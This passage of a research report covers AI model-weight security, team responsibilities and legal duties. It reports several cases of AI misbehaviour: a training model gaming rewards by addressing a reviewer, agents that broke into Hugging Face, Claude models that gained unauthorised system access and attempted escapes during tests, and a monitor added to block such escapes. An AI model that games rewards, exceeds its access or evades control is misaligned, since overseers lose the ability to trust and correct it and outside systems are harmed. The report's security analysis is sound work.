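This weakens the claim that intruders never reach weights, but it is not a confirmed theft of a leading developer's model. The weights belonged to customers and were incomplete, and access does not prove that anyone copied them. Incomplete weights could still be valuable if a customer had adapted a public model, because a thief could download the rest. The attackers were criminals, whereas much of the concern about weight theft is about state attackers.

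A count of stolen weights also leaves out distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, with targets including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose six leading developers have each held valuable weights for five years, a total of 30 developer-years, and no theft has become public. If each developer had a 10% chance of a theft every year, and every theft became public, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. An annual rate above roughly 10% is therefore unlikely. The 95% upper bound is 9.5%, the rate at which the chance of seeing no thefts would be 5%.

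That is weak reassurance, and it is weaker still if some thefts go undetected. If half do, the upper bound doubles to about 20% a year, because a true rate of 20% would produce a detected rate of only 10%. If nine in ten go undetected, the bound is about 95%, and the clean record is almost no evidence that the rate is low. One confirmed theft would raise the original bound from about 10% to about 15%.

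The record is also weak evidence for choosing between the lower rates a company might use in planning. If half of thefts go unseen, the chance of a clean record is 86% at a true rate of 1% a year and 47% at 5%, so a clean record favours the lower rate by less than two to one. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that developers' risks are independent. But models have become more valuable, and one group might attack several developers, so a clean record from 2022 is a poor guide to 2027.

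Many thefts would probably go unseen. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, usually through a ransom note, but spies have no reason to reveal themselves. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when they were discovered, and 122 days in espionage cases. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, warns in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly delete logs after 90 days. In at least half of the espionage cases, such a company would have deleted its records of the break-in before discovering it. The median also covers only intruders who were eventually found.

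The bias is reversed for open databases, because security companies scan the internet for exposed systems and get publicity when they find one at a famous company. Verizon says that security researchers discover misconfigurations more often than anyone else does. Wiz found the leaks at the Forbes AI 50 companies and DeepSeek's open database by looking for them. Outsiders can't search a developer's internal network for a spy in the same way.

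Suppose there are 50 exposures for every theft, and the public hears about 60% of exposures but only 10% of thefts. The public would then hear about 300 exposures for every theft, six times the true ratio. The number of exposures doesn't measure harm, since many end before anyone misuses the data. But the number of confirmed breaches is too low, because the owner of an open database often cannot tell who has read it.

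### A budget with invented numbers

A company can compare two projects by their effect on its expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. The figures in this example are invented, and each covers one year.

A developer has a 50% chance of an exposure that would cost it $2 million. A $200,000 control, such as daily scanning with someone assigned to fix what it finds, would cut the chance to 10%. The expected loss would fall by $800,000, from $1 million to $200,000.

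The same developer faces a 1% chance that someone will steal its weights, which would cost it $1 billion. A $20 million programme that halves this chance would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, or by $25 million if the chance of theft is 5%.

| Project | Cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control against exposure | $0.2 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $4.00 |
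| Programme against theft, at a 1% chance | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0.25 |
| Programme against theft, at a 5% chance | $20 million | $50 million | $25 million | $1.25 |
| Control that also removes a fifth of a 1% chance of theft | $0.2 million | $11 million | $8.2 million | $14.00 |

The cheap control is a good investment whatever the company believes about theft. The programme pays for itself only if the chance of theft is above 4%, and the company cannot tell from the public record whether its own chance is 1% or 5%. The damage estimate matters just as much, since at a 1% chance the programme would break even if a theft cost $4 billion.

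The last row covers the case where the exposed system also holds a key that leads towards the weights. The control then saves $800,000 on the exposure and another $2 million on theft, or $10 million on theft if the chance of theft is 5%. In the 5% case, the control reduces the chance to 4%, which leaves less risk for the expensive programme to remove. Halving the remaining risk saves $20 million, so the programme only breaks even.

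Closing one route produces the extra saving only if the thief has no equally good alternative. A criminal looking for any open server will move on to another company, but a group that wants this company's model may try a supplier or bribe an employee. If those routes work just as often, closing the first one saves nothing on the theft. The company should therefore ask its testers to try other routes after they find one closed.

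Cheap controls also become less useful as the company adds more of them. If another $200,000 would cut the chance of exposure from 10% to 5%, the expected saving is only $100,000. Fixing common mistakes first therefore makes sense for the early, cheap fixes, but at some point the company would do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

The example may understate the programme's value because it leaves out two things. First, a shielded building lasts for years. If the $20 million were a single payment for five years of protection, it would save $25 million on average even at a 1% chance, ignoring running costs. Second, the example counts only the company's own loss. If thieves used the model to attack hospitals or power stations, other people would suffer much of the harm, so a government might reasonably pay for protection that the company wouldn't find worth buying.

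### Basics first, or an early start on the slow work

Incident responders usually advise fixing the basics first. Kutscher says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures, and Verizon recommends that companies keep track of their systems and suppliers, patch their systems, and practise responding to an attack. These measures cost little, bring results within months, and can be checked by the company. A developer that still leaves copies of its model weights on laptops would gain little protection from paying for an isolated building to store them.

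This argument goes too far if it is taken to mean that the most common attacks are the most damaging. Most breaches in the yearly reports are not attempts to steal something worth a billion dollars. Some basic defenses also fail against skilled attackers. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit new flaws an average of an estimated seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Perfect patching would not stop such an attack, though narrow permissions could still limit the damage.

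The case for starting early on defences against states is that they take a long time to build. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly but would probably need years to secure their hardware supply chains and facilities. If a company waits for a confirmed theft before starting on a defence that takes three years to build, it will already have lost a model and will remain exposed for three more years.

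An early start can also waste money. A company may design a building around chips it no longer uses by the time the building opens, or misjudge what states can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. But much of the early work is fairly cheap. A developer can choose a site, put security terms in its chip contracts and design a separate network before committing to the full cost of construction, and it can stop if the threat proves smaller than it feared.

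Others reply that companies don't always have to choose between basic and advanced defences. A company cannot reach RAND's highest security level, SL5, without the measures in the lowest, SL1. Deleting old copies of the weights and replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones both protect the weights from careless engineers and foreign intelligence services. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators whoever the intruder was.

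The reply is right about these shared measures, but organizations must still choose how much effort to give the others. Radio shielding will not stop an employee from publishing a draft by mistake, and a key scanner will not catch a bribed engineer. Skilled security staff are scarce, and those who spend a year designing an isolated network cannot spend it fixing permissions.

The most defensible first step for a developer with valuable weights is to fix ordinary weaknesses on the systems that lead to the weights, since those fixes help against both common mistakes and skilled attacks. It should start the slow planning at the same time, without waiting to close every minor exposure. The large construction costs are harder to justify in general, because whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely theft is and how much harm it would do. A start-up that only adapts public models has much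 less reason to pay them.

### How AI-assisted attackers change the balance

AI agents could narrow the gap between the two threats by letting less skilled people carry out attacks that used to need specialists. Evidence from 2025 shows a modest effect. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had caught misusing its models for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical one sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Less than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare, meaning at most one known piece of malware used them. Kutscher also did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches.

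Those findings are already old, and the data covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught on its own service. Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication. Five months after the data ends, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing each step. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

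A 2026 review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, also titled *SoK*, identifies three effects of advanced AI on attacks: they cost less, more people can carry them out, and defenders have less time to respond. The review covers critical infrastructure such as power grids, but the same effects would apply to a GPU cluster.

Easier attacks matter especially because they change what an opportunist does after getting in. A criminal who mined cryptocurrency on every open server used to have little reason to read thousands of files on each one. An agent can read them with little effort, recognise a checkpoint or a key to a build pipeline, and continue the attack. An attack that began without a particular victim can then become a targeted one within hours.

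In the invented budget, this would strengthen the case for the cheap control. Suppose AI agents raised the chance of theft from 1% to 2%, and half of that 2% depended on the exposure that the control closes. The control would save $10 million on theft, up from $2 million. With the control in place, the expensive programme would halve the remaining 1%, so it would still save only $5 million.

The gap narrows much less for attacks that depend on people or physical access. An AI agent may help identify an employee with debts, but someone still has to persuade that employee to take a bribe. Tampering with a chip before delivery still requires access to the factory or the shipment. States can use AI too, and they can combine it with spies, equipment and a willingness to work on an attack for years, which a criminal using a commercial AI agent does not have.

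## Dividing the work between security teams and machine learning teams

Once a company has decided which defences to pay for, it has to decide who will run them. At most AI developers, three groups share the work. The security team protects the whole company, the machine learning (ML) team builds the models, and the platform team runs the clusters, storage and shared tools that the ML team uses. In a start-up, one engineer may do all three jobs.

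### What each team knows

Suppose a job reads an entire training dataset at two in the morning and sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. The security team can see which identity the job used and whether the address has appeared in earlier attacks, but it can't tell whether reading the entire dataset is unusual. An ML engineer knows that a job that removes duplicates has to read everything and should send the result back to the company's own storage. A platform engineer can find out who submitted the job and how to stop it without damaging other jobs on the same machines. Any of them, working alone, might allow a theft or destroy a week of legitimate work.

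Security staff know how to manage identities, restrict networks, monitor systems and respond to an intrusion without destroying the evidence, but they often know little about ML. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) described ML environments as "illegible" to security analysts. Many of the analysts interviewed for the paper assumed that popular libraries such as PyTorch had already been hardened against attacks on models.

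The ML team knows where the data came from and how it was selected, including choices that nobody wrote down, such as which websites a colleague dropped and why. It also knows which files can run code when loaded. It can test a model for tampering by asking the finished model and an earlier checkpoint the same questions and looking for differences that the training does not explain.

ML engineers also know what a normal training run looks like. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, usually falls fast and then slowly, with occasional jumps. A jump can come from a faulty GPU, a badly formatted batch of text or altered data. Someone who has watched many runs has the best chance of telling these apart. Other warnings appear only in what the model writes, where a network monitor would not pick them up. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),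 the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work, and discarded three days of training.

The platform team has the widest reach, because its default settings apply to every job that researchers start. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that companies use to train and run models, cites IBM research on how an attacker with valid credentials for Azure Machine Learning, BigML or Google's Vertex AI could poison training data or steal models. Such an attacker looks like an ordinary user, so platform engineers need to learn from the security team how attackers use stolen accounts and from the ML team how researchers behave. Platform engineers also have a reason to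 put off security updates, since their colleagues usually judge them by whether the clusters stay up.

To combine this knowledge, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that ML developers list the "high impact activities" in their systems and send records of them to the monitoring tools that security analysts already use. At an AI developer, the list might include copying a checkpoint, changing a training dataset and editing a test result. The ML team would choose the events, the platform team would record them and the security team would watch for them.

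### Security as someone else's job, 2020 to 2023

Early interview studies found little of this cooperation. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft spoke to both the model developer and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their ML systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one that rented ML as a service expected the provider to handle it. When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, nobody chose an attack on the ML supply chain or on software dependencies, which intruders later used to reach Mercor.

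*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners often confused attacks on models with other security problems. But they thought about whole workflows, whereas most academic research looked at single models. This wider view is more useful for defending against an intruder who moves from a package to a build pipeline to a company's data. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of ML security affected how they saw the threats.

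Besides a lack of knowledge, practitioners faced unclear responsibilities and poor contact between teams. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, several of whom had no contact with their company's security specialists. Participants disagreed about who should defend the models, naming a security programmer, the IT staff, web developers and the company's owner. Only one reported a team dedicated to the job. Teams within ML were also cut off from each other, and one data scientist said of a client's data, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train".

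Some participants in that study were also confident for the wrong reasons. One believed an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to feed its model deceptive inputs, although the company offered the model through an API. The researchers recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, so their participants may have been more isolated than permanent staff. All four studies also predate the large training clusters and coding agents of 2026, and most of the organisations they covered did not develop models for others.

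A newer but very small study suggests that the difference in outlook persists. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on ML, while the researchers found no such link for a background in ML. This contrast is fragile because the two results fell just on either side of the customary 5% cutoff for statistical significance. If work experience made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one for security work 3.5% of the time, and at least as strong as the one for ML work 5.6% of the time.

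### Who owns AI security now

Recent survey results differ on who leads AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) found that security teams led the protection of AI at 53% of organisations. Google paid for that survey of 300 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions. Security Magazine reports a survey by Acuvity, a company that sells AI security, in which chief information officers led AI security at 29% of companies and chief information security officers at 14.5%, behind chief data officers and infrastructure teams.

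The professional association ISACA asked more than 3,400 people in auditing, security and related work who would bear ultimate responsibility for AI. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 28% named the board or executives, 13% the chief information security officer, and 20% did not know.

These results can be reconciled, because a security team can do the daily work while an executive sets the budget and the board answers for any harm. Even so, 73% of the 250 IT and security leaders surveyed by HiddenLayer (2026) reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer sells such controls, and its summary does not define "conflict", which could range from a budget argument to a server that nobody patches. All four surveys mainly reached companies that use AI, and most respondents were IT and security staff, so they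 are weak evidence of how ML teams at leading developers see the matter.

Developers' public discussions give a different kind of evidence. Nguyen and colleagues started with about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and trained a small language model to pick out those about security. It selected 312,868. They read a random sample of 753, after removing 116 that the model had wrongly included, and labelled every problem and fix they found.

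| Area | Problems | Fixes | Fixes per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and servers | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The counts add up to more than 753 because a single discussion can contain several problems. Models and data made up 16% of the problems but less than 6% of the fixes. Security and platform engineers have long experience with problems in the first two rows and can use fixes from ordinary software, such as upgrading a package or removing an excessive permission. Problems with models and data need people who understand both ML and attackers, and the developers in these discussions seldom had a fix for them. They often changed the prompt or filtered the output without changing the model.

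The ratios are rough. A fix in one area sometimes solves a problem in another. For instance, when an attack used rescaled images to deceive a model, developers proposed stricter checks on the program's inputs. Incompatible files and components were the largest group of software problems, with 325 mentions, and many security teams would call those ordinary bugs. The sample also covers only open projects, so a company that cleans poisoned data in private would not appear in it. Still, respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had similar priorities. Of these respondents, 52% named data exposure as their top concern, and 10% named data poisoning.

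### Ten controls and who answers for them

A developer with separate teams could divide ten common controls as follows.

| Control | Does the work | Decides | Must be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and roles | Security | Security | Managers of the ML teams |
| Access to a dataset | Platform | Data custodian | Security; lawyers, if it holds personal data |
| Default settings and software on training machines | Platform | Platform | Security; researchers who use the machines |
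| Replacing a leaked key | The team that uses the key | Security | Platform |
| Outgoing traffic from clusters | Platform | Security | ML |
| Code that comes with outside models or datasets | ML reads it, platform isolates it | Security | The researcher who wants it |
| Checks for poisoned data | ML | Data custodian | Security |
| Testing a finished model for tampering | ML | The person who approves releases | Security |
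| Copying weights to a new place | Platform | Two approvers from different teams | The model's owner |
| Stopping a suspicious job | Platform | The security responder on duty | The job's owner, if anyone can reach them |

The third column matters most, because two teams that can both decide will each wait for the other. *CoSAI Wizards*, a tool based on a draft framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise assigns each concern to one primary party. Copying weights is a deliberate exception, because that control is meant to prevent anyone from approving a copy alone.

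The person who makes a decision should understand the risk and not be the only one who suffers from a delay. The security team therefore decides which outgoing traffic to allow, even though platform engineers write the rules, because a platform engineer with forty complaints from researchers has a strong incentive to open the connection. The data custodian decides how to handle suspected data poisoning because a security analyst cannot judge whether 3,000 nearly identical forum posts are an attack or a popular joke. Consultation needs a deadline so that a team cannot block a decision by failing to reply. For example, the security team can go ahead with a new traffic rule if the machine learning team has not answered within two working days.

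### A request to add a scraped dataset

Suppose a researcher wants to train on 40 million forum posts that a stranger scraped and published with a Python script for loading them. The researcher has seen good results from the dataset in a paper and wants to start tomorrow.

The researcher first submits a request that gives the source, exact version, purpose and licence, but does not download anything. A platform engineer then fetches the files onto an isolated machine with no keys and no route to internal systems, and records their fingerprints before anyone opens them. If the source no longer offers the requested version, the engineer returns the request to the researcher.

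Next, an ML engineer reads the loading script and works out whether the team needs it. Many such scripts only unpack files and rename columns, so the engineer can write a replacement in an hour. If the team does need the original, for example because it decodes an unusual format, a security engineer also checks it for operating system commands, code that searches for passwords, and disguised text. The request stops if the script downloads more code each time it runs, because its publisher could change that code after the review.

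The platform team then runs the approved script once, on a temporary machine without internet access, and saves the posts in a plain table format that contains no code. If the script tries to connect to the internet, the platform team stops the job and hands the case to security. The ML engineer should not just delete the offending line and try again, because the attempt may be a sign of an attack that has already reached other machines through other files.

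Once the posts are in a safe format, the ML team searches them for keys, private details and dangerous links, and runs its tests for poisoned data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who downloaded a dataset and found malicious and phishing links in it. Security can compare the links with lists of known malicious sites, but the ML team has to decide whether removing posts with malicious links would distort the dataset.

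The data custodian makes the final decision, after asking a lawyer about the licence and the personal information in the posts. Each approval covers one version of the dataset for one purpose. The platform team stores that version as read-only and adds its fingerprint to a register. When the researcher's job starts, the cluster compares the dataset with the register and blocks the job if they don't match. This automatic block makes the earlier checks effective because it also stops colleagues who have never heard of the procedure.

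The researcher may ask for an exception to meet a deadline. The custodian can postpone a data quality check for a small experiment whose model nobody will release, but cannot waive the security review of the script. The security team cannot waive the licence.

### Central approval or secure defaults

Security specialists disagree about how many requests people should review. With central approval, one group reviews each risky request. It applies the same standard to everyone, sees patterns across teams and leaves a record for investigators. But requests can arrive faster than the group can review them. Suppose researchers make 60 requests a week and five reviewers can each handle ten. The backlog grows by ten a week, and after ten weeks a new request waits two weeks. Such delays can also make the process less safe, because some researchers will copy the data to a personal account and tired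 reviewers will start approving requests they haven't read.

Formal guidance tends to favour requiring approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* call for approval chains that include senior managers, lawyers and compliance officers when a provider sets its audit policies. This process suits a policy that changes once a year, but it would be a poor way to handle a dataset that a researcher wants to try within days.

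Alternatively, the platform team can build safe settings into the tools and let ML teams make their own decisions within those limits. For example, a notebook starts without internet access, a job gets a short-lived credential for the datasets it names, and a converter strips code from incoming files. This cuts researchers' waits from days to minutes. Mink and colleagues interviewed practitioners, several of whom wanted something like this and said they would look for defences in the libraries and cloud services they already used.

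Defaults have drawbacks too, because one mistake in a shared template exposes every job that uses it, and a team under pressure may turn the protection off. ML teams also have a stake in the outcome of their own decisions. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants would not accept any defence that reduced a model's accuracy, and one who worked on financial models thought security staff should adapt to the modellers.

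Defaults suit common requests whose mistakes a team can undo, while central approval is worth the wait for the few requests whose mistakes it can't undo, such as copying weights or opening a new route out of a cluster. In the example, if safe defaults handled 50 of the 60 weekly requests, one reviewer could handle the other 10 without a backlog. The other four reviewers could test the defaults, since so many jobs depend on them.

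### Anthropic's reorganisation in 2026

Anthropic used both approaches in 2026, when it moved many staff into security work. Most of the changes began in April, before that summer's incidents, although its account is sometimes read as a response to them. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were using so many AI agents. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

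About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Among other things, the company made its clusters block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data.

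ML teams also had a bottleneck, because they were producing training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) faster than anyone could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month. Owners tested and repaired their environments while other teams rebuilt the review process and the underlying software. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but that figure includes broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on, so it is not a rate of security flaws.

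On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment. Anthropic says that its April work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempted escapes in real time and alerts a person.

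This account is Anthropic's own, and in August the company was still planning an independent review with the evaluator METR. Anthropic gave up months of product work and some research time, and nobody outside the company can say how many intrusions or bad training runs that prevented. But the order of events suggests that reassigning staff is not enough, since a company-wide effort still left the outside evaluators' test environments without close attention.

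### Signs of a bad division

An alert that nobody owns is the clearest sign that the work is badly divided. At Hugging Face, the monitoring system detected the intruders but did not page the engineer on duty. In other companies, alerts go to a shared mailbox that three teams can read, and each team assumes that another has dealt with them. A manager can test for this by picking ten recent alerts and asking who closed each one and why.

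Carelessly dismissed warnings are harder to spot, because their records look complete. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and wants the environments' owners to help make the warnings more accurate. Having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings would show how often correct ones are dismissed.

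When teams keep passing a ticket to one another, it suggests that nobody has been assigned to make the decision. Suppose a scanner finds an outdated version of PyTorch on the training machines. Security sends the ticket to ML, ML replies that the platform team maintains the software, and the platform team says that an upgrade would interrupt ML's training run. All three are right, and the flaw goes unfixed for months. The table above would require the platform team to consult the other two and then decide whether to upgrade now or isolate the machines until the run ends.

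Managers may be the last to notice gaps in AI governance. According to SANS's *2026 AI Survey Key Findings* (2026), half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal programme for governing AI, but practitioners disagreed. A programme that exists mainly in a policy document will not help an engineer who has to decide at night whether to stop a training run. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that a company should be able to say who can halt a system, under what conditions and how fast.

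Drills are a cheap way to find out whether teams can respond to an incident when key staff are away. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. A useful drill simulates the theft of a checkpoint on a Sunday, when the job's owner is out of reach. The responder has to find someone who can stop the job, save its current state and revoke its credentials, and the organisers time each step.

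## Dividing responsibility for data among developers, cloud providers and vendors

A developer, its cloud provider and its labelling vendor depend on contracts and the law to settle who does what, because no executive has authority over all three. The chief executive of an AI developer can settle a disagreement about who should fix something only when both teams are inside the company.

Doing the work, answering for it and being liable are separate responsibilities. The work includes setting passwords, reading alerts and deleting files. Whoever answers for it must make sure it gets done and explain what went wrong if it doesn't. A company is liable if a regulator or court can make it pay. If a vendor's engineer leaves a folder of a developer's user conversations public, the engineer has done the work badly, the developer has to answer to its users, and both the vendor and the developer may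 be liable.

### Where the cloud provider's job ends

Cloud providers use a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the service and the customer secures its own settings, identities and data. Amazon calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers are responsible for their data and identities in every type of service. Responsibility for most other things depends on what the customer rents.

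| | Rented machine | Managed training | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and separation between customers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and its updates | Customer | Provider, except inside a container that the customer supplies | Provider |
| Training code and packages | Customer | Customer | Provider or the model's maker |
| Safekeeping of the weights | Customer | Customer, once the job has saved them | Provider or the model's maker |
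| Internet access | Customer | Customer chooses, provider applies the choice | Provider protects the service; customer may limit where requests come from |
| Accounts, roles and keys | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Choice of data to send | Customer | Customer | Customer |

On a rented machine, the customer has to install security updates. With a managed training service such as Amazon's SageMaker, the customer supplies code and the location of its data, and Amazon starts the machines, runs the job and then shuts the machines down. The customer still chooses the job's permissions and controls its internet access, which is on by default unless the customer turns on a setting called network isolation. A malicious package in the training code could therefore send the dataset to an attacker without any failure on Amazon's side.

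A company that uses a hosted model, for instance through Amazon's Bedrock service, sends prompts and gets answers without managing any servers. But it still decides which employees and programs may send prompts, and what those prompts may include. Bedrock doesn't log prompts and answers in detail until the customer turns that logging on. Without those logs, the company will struggle to work out what someone who stole one of its access keys asked the model.

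Under the shared responsibility model, most of the exposures at AI companies were the customer's responsibility. 302.ai's Azure bucket, for example, was exposed without any fault in Azure. A kernel flaw that lets one customer reach another's data is the provider's responsibility. Responsibility for risky defaults is harder to assign. If a provider ships a service with internet access on and the customer never finds the setting, the mistake is the customer's under the model, although the provider could have prevented it for everyone by choosing a safer default.

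### Roles for more than two parties

An AI product often involves more companies than a cloud provider and its customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, lists 243 controls in 18 areas and shows which of five parties are responsible for each: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that connects models to tools and data, the company that builds the application, and the customer who uses it. A developer can go through the list with a vendor before signing a contract. Controls marked as shared need the most discussion, since each company may leave the work to another.

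The European standards body ETSI divides the roles differently in its AI security standard, EN 304 223. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys it within its own infrastructure, and data custodians look after the data. An organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and a system can have several custodians. For example, a labelling vendor that decides which of its staff can open a working copy of the data acts as custodian of that copy, while the developer remains custodian of the original.

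ETSI's standard gives cloud providers no separate role and instead requires developers and operators to make sure that their cloud contracts support its infrastructure requirements. A developer that transfers training data or a model to another organisation must involve the data custodian and securely dispose of what it no longer needs. This rule is useful because an engineer who hands over a project may not know about every copy of its data.

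In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking its digital fingerprints, signing approved changes, encrypting it and deleting it securely, but they leave each organisation to decide who does each task. A developer could take its list of tasks from this guidance, use the matrix to divide them between companies, and name a custodian responsible for each dataset, as ETSI recommends. None of the three documents is law, but a court or regulator may consider such guidance when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

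### Legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which includes most user conversations, and applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. An AI developer is usually the controller of conversations in its own consumer app, but it may be only a processor of the prompts that a business customer sends. If it uses those prompts for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28.

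Article 28 requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security and to have a contract with each one. The processor must follow documented instructions, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It needs written authorisation before bringing in another processor and remains fully liable to the controller for the other processor's failures.

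Under Article 32 of the GDPR, controllers and processors must both take security measures appropriate to the risk, such as encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing. A developer that leaves a storage bucket open to the public therefore can't excuse the mistake by pointing to its cloud provider's security certificate. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone harmed can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for the harm, and that company can then recover part of the money from the others.

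Regulators do fine processors for security failings. In March 2025, Britain's data protection regulator fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million under the UK GDPR for failings as a processor. Intruders had entered through an account without multi-factor authentication and taken personal information about 79,404 people.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any others they expect.

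California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model without causing such harm, the developer would have no duty to report it under SB 53, but would have to report it within five days under the EU code.

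| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | Where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| EU code of practice | Provider that has signed the code | EU AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
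| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| SB 53, imminent danger of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53. A vendor's employee could therefore report an incident that the developer had not.

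### The newest enforcement

The newest cases involve AI agents that attacked other companies, so they offer little guidance on how authorities would treat a stolen training set. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its catastrophic risks, but only if a single incident involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

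California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore turned to older and broader laws, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for alleged unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

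*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also argues that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face case, the year's best-known AI security incident, supports this argument because SB 53 did not require it to be reported.

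Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has had the power to investigate providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission still said it had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

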